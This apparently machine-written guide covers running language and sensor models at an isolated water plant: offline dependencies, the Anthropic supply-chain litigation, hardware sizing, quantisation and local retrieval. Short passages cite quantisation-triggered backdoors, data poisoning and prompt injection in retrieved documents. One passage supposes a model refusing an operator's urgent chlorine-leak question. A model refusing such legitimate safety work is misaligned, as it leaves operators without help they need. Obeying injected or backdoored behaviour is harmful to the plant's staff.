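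Computer clocks also drift slowly without an outside time source, and an ordinary one may gain or lose 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Kerberos, a widely used login system, by default rejects a machine whose clock differs from the server's by more than five minutes. Two clocks that each drift 1.7 seconds a day in opposite directions reach that limit after 87 days. A satellite receiver would keep them accurate, but it depends on a radio signal that an attacker can jam or fake. A site that cannot accept that risk can use a rubidium atomic clock, which drifts by well under a second a year.

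Publicly trusted web certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days, and the limit is due to fall further, so an isolated site needs its own issuing authority. Some programs also check with the issuer that a certificate is still valid, and may reject the connection if they get no reply.

Suppose the plant's language model sends each draft answer to a hosted safety filter, an outside service that checks it for dangerous instructions. If the filter doesn't respond and the program releases the answer anyway, operators receive an unchecked answer that looks the same as a checked one. Withholding the answer is inconvenient but safer. The engineers should set the program to withhold unchecked answers even after they install a local filter, because that filter can crash too.

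Some programs download a component the first time they run, such as the file used to divide text into tokens, and then keep a copy. Because they can run offline from that copy, the dependency can go unnoticed until a disk fails and an engineer has to rebuild the machine without a connection.

### What it needs for repair and change

Many suppliers diagnose faults by logging in remotely. A site that forbids this needs someone on its staff who has practised the repair, or a technician who can arrive within a stated time. Without either, a fault that the supplier's engineer would fix in an hour may stop the model for a week.

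Engineers can calculate how many spare parts to keep. Suppose the plant's server has eight accelerators, the processors that run the language model. Each has a 5% chance of failing in a year, and the plant must run for three years without deliveries. The expected number of failures is 8 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.2. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and independent events, two spares will be enough with a probability of 88%, and three with a probability of 97%. The calculation doesn't cover a power surge that destroys several accelerators at once, so the spares should not be kept in the same cabinet as the server.

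Manuals, lists of error codes and installation files may exist only on the supplier's website. Copying them is simple but easily forgotten. The plant should keep the instructions for restarting the language model on paper, because staff can't ask the model for them while it is down.

Updating the models in-house is harder. The plant can keep the old version of the language model when a new one comes out, but then it also keeps the old version's faults and any security holes in the software that runs it. The sensor model goes out of date when the plant's equipment changes. A new pump, for example, changes the normal pattern of vibration, so the model may raise false alarms or miss real faults. To retrain it locally, the plant needs saved sensor readings, the training program and somebody who can use both.

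Evaluation may also depend on an outside service, because some test programs send a model's answers to a hosted language model for grading. Engineers can avoid this by comparing the answers with a fixed list of correct ones or by running their own grading model on site. If a plant's engineers can do neither, they may still be able to install a new version, but they won't know whether it is worse than the old one.

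### The disconnection test

An inventory contains only the dependencies that somebody found, so engineers use the disconnection test to look for others. They should run it on a duplicate of the system if they have one, or during planned maintenance with the chlorine pump on its conventional controller.

1. Set the target. The plant decides that both models must keep working for 90 days without outside help.
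2. Cut the link. Staff unplug the cable and switch off every modem and wireless card, including the supplier's maintenance line. A firewall rule is a poor substitute because it may let some traffic through.
3. Restart everything cold. A running system may hold addresses, passwords and licence approvals in memory, so staff turn off all the machines before starting any of them again. They also rebuild one machine from a blank disk, using only files held on site.
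4. Move the clock forward. At day 90 everything should still work. Staff then move it past the expiry of every certificate and licence, note what fails, and try to renew each one locally.
5. Run the system under its normal load for a set period. Thirty-five days would include every weekly and monthly job. During that time staff replace a part, restore a backup and return to an earlier version of a model.
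6. Fix what failed and repeat the test.

A cold start often exposes circular dependencies. The login server may not be able to find its database until the name server is running, while the name server waits for the login server. A cold start also exposes delays. If the language model's program looks up ten outside names and waits 30 seconds for each, it takes five minutes longer to start, which matters if operators need it after a power cut.

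The main reason to use a duplicate is that moving the clock can do damage. Programs may delete records that appear to be out of date, and some licence software treats a clock that goes backwards as tampering and locks itself.

Setting the clock forward triggers expiry dates but does not reproduce gradual changes, such as a disk filling up over 90 days. In a 35-day test, the unsent telemetry takes up 42 of the 100 free gigabytes, so the system appears to pass, but in 90 days the telemetry would need 108 gigabytes. Engineers therefore have to measure anything that grows or drifts during the test and project it to the end of the target period.

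A passed test is good evidence that the system can start and run alone, and some evidence that staff can repair it. It gives little evidence about whether they can change it without outside help, because a model rarely becomes obsolete in 35 days.

### What a supplier still controls after the link is cut

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, reached the courts in March 2026. Anthropic makes versions of its Claude model for national-security customers, and the dispute was over the company's bans on using Claude for autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance. Much of the argument in court was about how much power a supplier keeps once its model runs on a network the supplier cannot access.

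According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Department worked under such terms until September 2025, when it first insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, which barred Anthropic from Department contracts and barred contractors from using its products in their work for the Department.

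According to the brief, once Claude is running in a classified government system, Anthropic has "no ability to access, alter, or shut it down" and "no back door or remote kill switch". The model is "static", so it does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot push unapproved changes to it. The brief also states that the company cannot see how the Department uses the model or reach the monitoring software around it. If cleared Anthropic engineers work on a deployed model, the Department grants them access and supervises them. Anthropic can therefore influence the model "only prior to operational deployment", and the government tests every model before that point.

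Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Department's fears in a memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also doubted whether the company would let its software keep working, because an Anthropic executive had once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this reflected a misunderstanding. Michael further argued that the usage terms gave the company an "operational veto", and that it might "surreptitiously alter" Claude before or during a military operation.

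Anthropic has the stronger argument about whether it could shut down or alter a running model. A copy of the weights on an isolated machine can run without its maker's permission, and the operator can confirm this with a disconnection test. Anthropic also points out that Michael's memorandum identifies no attempt to disrupt an operation. The usage terms were a contractual limit, and the company had no means of enforcing them on an isolated network.

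A static model can still behave according to decisions its developer made during training. Suppose the developer of the water plant's language model trained it to refuse questions about releasing chlorine gas, because a poisoner might ask them. An operator with a leaking cylinder might get the same refusal. This can happen without the supplier touching the plant's computers, and cutting the link would not prevent it, because the refusal was trained into the model's weights. Testing before installation may reveal such behaviour, but only if the tests include a question that triggers it.

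### The rulings in Washington and California

On 25 September 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Henderson dissented. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on, block or disrupt its operation.

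The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as accepting that Anthropic may act "with noble intentions" but finding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court answered the claim about a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A buyer that needs improvements will go back to the supplier, which decides how the next version behaves.

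The unpredictability of language models strengthens this reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might justify the exclusion. A buyer has to trust the company that trained a large language model because no test can check a new version completely.

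But the argument applies to any supplier, because a company that accepts "all lawful uses" also trains the next version and could do so badly or dishonestly. Anthropic similarly argued that the Department had not explained how different contract language would reduce the risks it listed. The Department could reply that a supplier willing to sign is less likely to obstruct it, but that is a judgement about the supplier's intentions, and the contract gives no technical protection if the judgement is wrong.

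Anthropic also argued that the Department had punished it for its public views on AI safety. The majority disagreed, because the Department had worked with the company for two years while Anthropic expressed the same views. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", the majority wrote (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, 2026).

Judge Henderson read the law more narrowly. She took "manipulate" to cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage", and not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right about this incentive, the new supplier will be afraid to state its limits openly, and the Department will not have gained a more independent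 source of models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different result on 27 August, under another statute. It set aside a second designation that Hegseth had made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law specific to the Department. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's justification, "The record is slim." In a March ruling, the court had refused to treat the company's "forthright insistence on the usage restrictions" as a sign that it would become a saboteur.

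The two rulings are compatible. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under § 3252, because that statute defines the risk more narrowly than the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit held only that those conclusions do not control cases under the 2018 law. The designation under § 3252 is therefore void, and the one under the 2018 law remains in force.

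Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. An operator that cannot train its own model will still depend on an outside supplier for its next model, however the court interprets the word "manipulate".

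### What replacing a model costs

On 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, a period that ended on 2 September. Contractors had to meet the same deadline.

Accounts differ on how difficult this would be. The Department gave every system the same six-month deadline, which implies that six months would be enough for all of them. Anthropic argued that nobody who feared sabotage would keep Claude in critical military systems for that long. It also quoted officials who called Claude "far and away the best" model, which suggests that a replacement would do the work less well. The D.C. Circuit considered a different burden, accepting that examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty", and that the Secretary could prefer "a clean break".

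Each of these covers a different part of the work, and none is an estimate of the total. The technical swap means connecting a new model to the existing programs. Revalidation means repeating the tests that showed the old model was fit for its job. Staff then have to learn the new model's weaknesses, because their experience of the old one's mistakes no longer helps.

At the water plant, the technical swap might take an engineer 24 hours if the new language model accepts the same kind of requests as the old one. The plant also has to revalidate the system with 400 test questions. Two people independently check each answer against the manuals, which takes each of them ten minutes, and faults found in the first round make a second round necessary. Revalidation therefore takes 400 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 16,000 minutes, or about 267 hours. Training 25 operators for four hours each adds 100 hours. The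 total is 391 hours, of which the swap accounts for 6%. An engineer's estimate of three days and a manager's estimate of ten weeks of one person's time may both be right, because the engineer is counting only the swap.

The proportions depend on how the plant built its system. If engineers have spent months adjusting instructions and connected tools to one model's behaviour, the swap itself becomes expensive. If nobody kept the old test questions, staff must write new ones before they can revalidate the system. In a large organisation, somebody must first find everywhere the model is used, including inside products bought from contractors. An up-to-date inventory would shorten that search.

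Official approval can take longer than all the engineering. Anthropic reports that its security clearance for classified work followed 18 months of vetting. A replacement supplier that already has clearance avoids that delay, but the new system may still need approval. Suppose a classified project takes 60 days to choose and buy a model, 45 to test it and 90 to have its security approved. If these steps happen one after another, they take 195 days, 15 more than the order allowed.

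### Contract terms, escrow, a second model or retraining

Contract terms are the cheapest protection. The buyer can ask for a permanent right to use each delivered version, long notice before the supplier withdraws, and a description of what changed in each new version. The buyer can also fix the permitted uses for the length of the contract. Anthropic lists similar clauses, including acceptance criteria and limits on particular missions, among the milder measures the Department could have taken.

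Contracts are weak protection when the parties disagree about the terms, as they did here. A court may award damages for a breach, but it cannot quickly provide a replacement model.

In an escrow arrangement, an independent agent holds a copy of the model's weights, the software that runs them and the instructions, and releases them to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws. Escrow is most useful to customers of hosted models, since those who run a model on site usually have the files already. The customer should test the deposit once a year by starting the model from it, because an incomplete copy is useless and would otherwise go unnoticed until it was needed.

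Suppliers have good reason to resist putting model weights in escrow, since the weights are among their most valuable property. The escrow agent is also another outside party, and it may refuse to release anything while lawyers argue over whether the supplier has really withdrawn. Even if the release goes smoothly, the customer gets only the model it already had. It still cannot make the next version without the training data, the training software and a great deal of computing power, so escrow does not stop the model from becoming outdated.

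An operator can change models quickly if it keeps a second model from another developer installed and has put it through the same acceptance test. In the 195-day example, the purchase, testing and approval would be complete before the order arrived, and the operator might switch within days. The second model almost doubles the testing needed every year and may never be used. Staff also need some practice with it, or they will first discover its weaknesses in an emergency.

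Two models from different developers may share faults if the developers used similar training data, or if one built its model from the other's weights. The models may also refuse the same requests. And if the government can exclude any supplier whose terms it dislikes, as Judge Henderson feared, it could exclude both for the same reason. The operator should ask where each model came from before counting them as independent.

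An operator can directly address its dependence on new versions only by using a model it can retrain. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Department needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, and calls the Department's strategy for acquiring the necessary rights conflicted. Besides legal rights, an operator needs the weights in a form it can alter, along with suitable data, hardware and people.

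Small models suit this approach. The plant might retrain its sensor model overnight on its own readings. Very few operators could train a large language model from scratch, but an operator can adjust an open-weight model with further training, which may remove an unwanted refusal or teach it the plant's vocabulary. Most of the model's abilities, and any hidden faults, still come from the original developer. Every adjustment also requires new tests, and a plant that trains its own models has to guard its data against poisoning.

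The water plant should therefore treat its two models differently. It can keep the sensor model independent as long as it has an engineer who can retrain it, so it should train a second engineer before the first one leaves. For the language model, it can keep the current version, hold another developer's model as a backup, and decide in advance how outdated either model's answers may become before operators go back to the printed manuals.

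## Choosing a model and sizing the hardware to run it on site

How an operator obtains a model largely determines whether the operator can keep using it after the supplier withdraws. The main options are a small model trained for one task, an open-weight language model, a closed model that the supplier delivers as files, and a model in the supplier's isolated cloud region. The choice also determines how much hardware the operator must buy.

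### Four ways to obtain a model

| Option | What the operator can inspect | What it can change | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for one task | Weights, training data and training program | Everything, including retraining from scratch | Everything |
| Open-weight language model | Weights and the code that runs them, but rarely the training data | Behaviour, through further training, and the number of bits per weight | The downloaded version, within its licence |
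| Closed model delivered as files | Its answers, and whatever else the contract allows | Instructions and connected documents, but usually not the weights | The delivered version, if the contract allows it and the software needs no outside approval |
| Supplier's isolated cloud region | Its answers, and any logs the supplier provides | Instructions and connected documents | Its own data and test questions, but not the model |

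The small model gives the operator the most control. The water plant's sensor model might have 50,000 parameters (weights). At 4 bytes each, they would take up 200 kilobytes, and the model would run on a cheap industrial computer.

Engineers who have a language model's weights can run as many tests as they like, confirm that the files have not changed, and retrain the model if they find a fault. But nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading its billions of weights.

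Closed models delivered as files suit customers who need the strongest models and have the influence to get them. A water plant is unlikely to get one. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four agreements include an exchange of information between the company and the military. A buyer with secret data should therefore check what the contract requires it to share, even if the model runs on an isolated network.

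An isolated cloud region is a data centre that a cloud company runs for a restricted group of customers, without a connection to the public internet. The customer doesn't have to buy accelerators, but the supplier still controls the machines and the model. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is similar in that it serves only government users, though it handles unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported in mid-June that it had not yet launched.

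Customers can also lose a hosted model suddenly. In June 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline, days after releasing them, to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) reported that parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5 that month. Holding the model files protects an operator if the supplier shuts down its service, but not if the operator's own government bans use of the model.

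### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, runs a closed model on its own supercomputer, Venado. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI said it planned to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" there. The o-series models reason through a problem before answering.

OpenAI chose o3. In May 2025 it brought the model's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

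The public accounts show that a supplier will deliver a leading closed model to a customer's isolated machine, but none covers whether the laboratory may inspect or retrain the weights, whether OpenAI can demand them back, or on what terms the laboratory gets new versions. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, is even less specific about the model, referring only to "o-series" models (NNSA, 2025).

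Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI appears to have announced a later model for Venado by early December 2026. If Venado still runs o3, the laboratory has kept its independence but is using weights installed about a year and a half ago, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since then.

Venado is also a poor guide to the hardware another operator needs. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining a processor with an accelerator, but does not say how many run o3. OpenAI has not published o3's size. If each chip has 96 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory, a common amount for this type, even a model with 5,600 GB of weights would fit on 59 chips, or about 2% of the machine.

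The laboratory's experience is more useful for planning. Vox reports that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start, and that moving Venado to the secure network cut off several research projects that were using the machine. Supercomputers there now last three to five years, down from five or six. Replacements can also arrive late. The laboratory planned a new AI machine for 2026, but NNSA (2026) expects full deployment of the laboratory's next two, Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028. An operator should therefore plan to run its present hardware for at least a year longer than the supplier's schedule suggests.

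### Palantir and NVIDIA's open models

In June 2026 the software company Palantir announced a system for running NVIDIA's Nemotron open-weight models in air-gapped environments. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promises government agencies and infrastructure operators that they can run the models on their own machines, train them on their own data, and keep full ownership of the results, including the weights. That is more than Los Alamos is known to have.

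NVIDIA is describing a product here and names no agency that uses it. It also does not give the size of the models, the number of accelerators or any test results, so it publishes no support here for calling the models "frontier-quality". An earlier hardware design from the two companies uses eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra accelerators per unit, according to Particle.news' *Palantir, Nvidia Release Sovereign AI OS Blueprint for On‑Prem AI*.

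A buyer who owns the weights still has to consider the rest of the system. The models run inside several Palantir programs, and NVIDIA sells a software suite to support them. The buyer should find out whether the weights would still run on other software if Palantir withdrew, and should run the disconnection test on each of these programs.

NVIDIA also encourages agencies to keep training the models on new data and feedback from daily use. The models must be tested again after each round of training, so an operator can collect feedback all year but should retrain on a schedule.

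### How far open-weight models trail

An operator who chooses an open-weight model usually gives up some ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. When it introduced version 5 on 27 October, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The highest-scoring models that an operator could download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3.

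The difference has since grown. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026) reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 19 points above Kimi's October score.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. It grew from 3 points to 12 when the firm moved to version 5 of the index, which changed or replaced most of the tests. In the new version, 60% of the index comes from tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap may have widened because developers of open-weight models had tuned them to the public tests, or because the new tests contain more long tasks, in which small mistakes add up. It isn't clear from the announcement which matters more.

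Neither figure predicts well how a model will do at finding the right step in a pump manual, so the water plant should write its own private questions and compare the candidates on those. A model 12 points behind on the index may be just as good at this narrower job. A model's country of origin can matter more than its score, because some Western government networks exclude Chinese models, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and the developer of GLM are all Chinese.

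### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, equal to the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 GB | 117 GB | 59 GB |
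| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* reports that it uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or an estimated 50 billion parameters. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts must stay loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

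Model files are larger than the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter. Willison (2025) describes a 658 GB version of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model with a trillion parameters that its developer trained for use at 4 bits. The formula gives only 500 GB because some parts of the model keep more bits and the file also holds scaling factors. If Kimi K3 exceeds its formula by the same 32%, it needs about 1,840 GB. One unit of eight Blackwell Ultra accelerators, with up to 288 GB each, has about 2,300 GB, which leaves about 460 GB for everything else.

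The largest other use of memory is the attention cache. When a language model produces a token, it compares it with all the earlier tokens in the conversation. To avoid repeating work, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called a key and a value. The memory per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the heads are parallel units within a layer and the head dimension is the length of each list. With 80 layers, 8 heads, a dimension of 128 and 2 bytes, this is 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 32,000 tokens needs about 10.5 GB. Each user needs a separate cache, so ten operators with conversations of that length need 105 GB, three times as much as the weights at 4 bits.

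The result is very different for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 64, so each token takes 73,728 bytes and 32,000 tokens take 2.4 GB. Half of its layers look back only 128 tokens, so the cache actually takes about 1.2 GB. Kimi K3 also has layers that store a fixed amount of data regardless of conversation length, so the formula would overstate its cache. Engineers should take these details from the configuration file that comes with the weights.

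Suppose the plant's server has eight accelerators with 48 GB each, for a total of 384 GB. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB at 16 bits, ten long conversations need 105 GB, and the engineers allow another 10% for temporary results. The total is about 270 GB, so the model fits.

The model may no longer fit in memory if one accelerator fails. Many inference programs divide a model evenly over two, four or eight accelerators, so losing one could leave the plant with only four it can use, or 192 GB. Storing the weights at 4 bits would reduce the memory needed to 154 GB, but the plant would be running altered weights. It could instead keep the 16-bit weights and limit each conversation to 8,000 tokens, which would shrink the caches to 26 GB and the total to about 183 GB. Limiting conversations is easier to defend because the plant has already tested those weights, although it must also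 test the shorter limit.

A newer model might help even more. The published files for gpt-oss-120b are about 65 GB. With ten caches and the same allowance, the model needs about 85 GB, which fits on two of the plant's accelerators.

A model must fit in memory to run, and memory speed largely determines how fast it runs. For one user, the machine reads all the active weights for every token it produces, so tokens per second cannot exceed the memory speed divided by the size of those weights. Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion parameters per token, or at least 16 GB at 4 bits. An Apple M3 Ultra reads about 819 GB a second, which gives a ceiling of 51 tokens a second. Willison quotes a developer who ran the model on two of these machines and got 15 tokens a second. At that speed, the developer's answer of about 3,500 tokens took nearly four minutes. Calculating the ceiling can rule out hardware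 that is too slow, but confirming that a machine is fast enough requires a trial with the expected number of users.

### What quantisation changes

Quantisation means storing weights in fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If the weights in a group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, those values can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. If the group also contains a weight of −8, the values have to be about 1 apart, and 0.234 becomes 0. Quantisation programs therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own scaling factor.

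Quantisation often reduces accuracy on standard tests only slightly. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2025), Kurtic, Marques and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the open-weight Llama 3.1 models. The models lost practically no accuracy with an 8-bit floating-point format and 1% to 3% with well-tuned 8-bit integers. Storing only the weights in 4 bits worked about as well as the 8-bit integers. These results are a good reason to consider quantisation, but they come from a single model family that is now old.

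How an operator runs a model can matter as much as the number of bits. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models with copies the firm ran itself. In results published on 9 November, 24 of the hosted versions scored lower by a statistically significant margin. If none had a real loss, chance would produce only two or three such results. Providers quantise weights, write their own low-level code, limit the length of answers and sometimes introduce bugs, and the index does not separate these causes. It also misses small losses, because the combined score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. A plant that runs the model itself can make the same mistakes, so it should compare its installation's scores with those published by the developer.

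There is less evidence about how quantisation affects safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Many quantisation methods adjust the stored weights to keep errors small on a sample of ordinary text. If the sample contains few dangerous requests, the method does little to preserve refusals. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can also prepare weights that behave normally until the user quantises them.

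The plant can check whether the 4-bit version has lost refusals by giving both versions the same 200 questions. Suppose it does worse on ten and better on two. If quantisation made no difference, a split at least that uneven among those 12 would happen only about 4% of the time, so the engineers should treat the loss as real. Overall scores of 96% and 92% from two separate sets of questions would be much weaker evidence.

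Results from attack tests on the 16-bit version do not carry over to the 4-bit version either. An attack written for the 16-bit version may fail on the 4-bit one, but an attacker who has both can write a new attack. For the small sensor model, a certified bound applies only to the exact weights that the engineers analysed, so they need to quantise the model before calculating the bound.

Some developers train a model to run with 4-bit weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking. Running it this way loses no quality relative to the developer's own tests, which used the same weights. An operator with limited memory should prefer such a model to one the operator would have to compress.

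### Looking things up in local documents

An isolated model cannot search the web, but it can use documents stored on site. A local retrieval system finds passages relevant to the operator's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

1. A program divides the manuals into passages of about 400 tokens.
2. A small embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists.
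3. When an operator asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector q.
4. The program compares q with each passage vector d by calculating q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
5. It gives the language model the five best passages with the question, and shows the operator the pages they came from.

Retrieval needs little additional hardware. If 20,000 pages yield 60,000 passages, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes, the index takes about 246 megabytes. Five passages add 2,000 tokens to each question, or about 0.66 GB of attention cache in the 70-billion-parameter model. The embedding model, which engineers often forget, must also run on site.

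Vector similarity works badly for part numbers, since pumps P-204 and P-240 may have nearly identical vectors. Running a keyword search alongside the vector search corrects this. Retrieval can also return anything in the archive, including outdated manuals, which somebody has to remove, and passages that contain prompt injections.

Engineers should measure search accuracy and answer accuracy separately. Suppose the search finds the right page for 92 of 100 test questions and the model answers 95% of those correctly, giving about 87 right answers. A better language model could correct at most five of the 13 failures, while the other eight require improving the search or adding a missing manual.

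A model that can search still needs built-in knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that a model has to know what to search for, and gives the example of one that misreads an abbreviation and looks up the wrong thing. In water treatment, PAC can mean polyaluminium chloride, which makes dirt clump together, or powdered activated carbon, which removes tastes and smells. A model that picks the wrong meaning may find an accurate manual page about the wrong chemical.

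### Choosing a model that admits ignorance

When the search finds nothing useful, the model can decline to answer or make something up. An online service might look further or pass the question to a stronger model. The isolated plant can do neither, so it should choose a model partly for how often it declines in such cases. *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a conference talk about putting a language model into an air-gapped defence system, lists "hallucination you can't fix by swapping an API" among the difficulties.

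The AA-Omniscience test measures this tendency with factual questions on more than 40 topics. Scores range from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and gives no penalty for declining to answer. It also calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

These guessing rates vary widely among the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

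All four are closed models, so the plant cannot download them, and their rates do not predict those of open-weight models. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, the test included both kinds, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The plant should therefore look up the current rate for each exact open-weight version it is considering, and expect that rate to change if it quantises or retrains the model.

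An example shows how much the rate can matter. Suppose one model can answer 70% of the plant's questions and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another can answer 60% and guesses on 4% of the rest. The results for 1,000 questions are as follows.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 700 | 177 | 123 |
| Second model | 600 | 16 | 384 |

The first model gives 100 more correct answers and 161 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 62% (100/161) as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true for drafting a newsletter. But a wrong step in restarting a chlorine pump can injure somebody, whereas an operator who gets no answer opens the printed manual.

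Public rates come from questions without documents attached, so the plant also needs to test the model with its own document search switched on. Engineers can write 50 plausible questions whose answers aren't in the manuals, such as how to restart a pump the plant has never owned. If the model declines all 50, they can be 95% confident that it guesses on fewer than about 6% of questions like these. The test should also include questions whose answers are in the manuals, because a model that declines everything would pass the first part.

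## Making the same input give the same output

Repeatability lets the plant's engineers tell a real change from random variation. If a new version of the language model gives a different answer to a question about the dosing pump, they need to know that the old version would have repeated its answer. Most installations cannot guarantee this, even with settings that seem to remove randomness.

A language model calculates a score for every token that could come next, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. Answers to the same question still vary at temperature 0, where the program always takes the token with the highest score, because the scores change slightly from run to run.

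### Why the scores change

Computers round the result of each addition to a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 2.00 and seven copies of 0.004, whose exact total is 2.028. One processor core working from left to right calculates 2.00 + 0.004 = 2.004, rounds it to 2.00, and does the same six more times, ending with 2.00. If two cores take four numbers each, one again gets 2.00, but the other gets 0.016. Together they make 2.016, which rounds to 2.02.

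Suppose this total is the score for the word "open" in an instruction about a valve, and "close" scores 2.01. The model writes "close" with one core and "open" with two. Near-ties like this are uncommon, but a long answer offers many chances for one. Many models also run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. An inference server processes requests in batches to make better use of the accelerator. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program for the accelerator, and the fastest way to divide a sum among the cores depends on the batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so several cores split each sum. An operator who asks about a pump at three in the morning, when there are few requests, may therefore get a different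 answer from one who asks the same question during a busy shift change.

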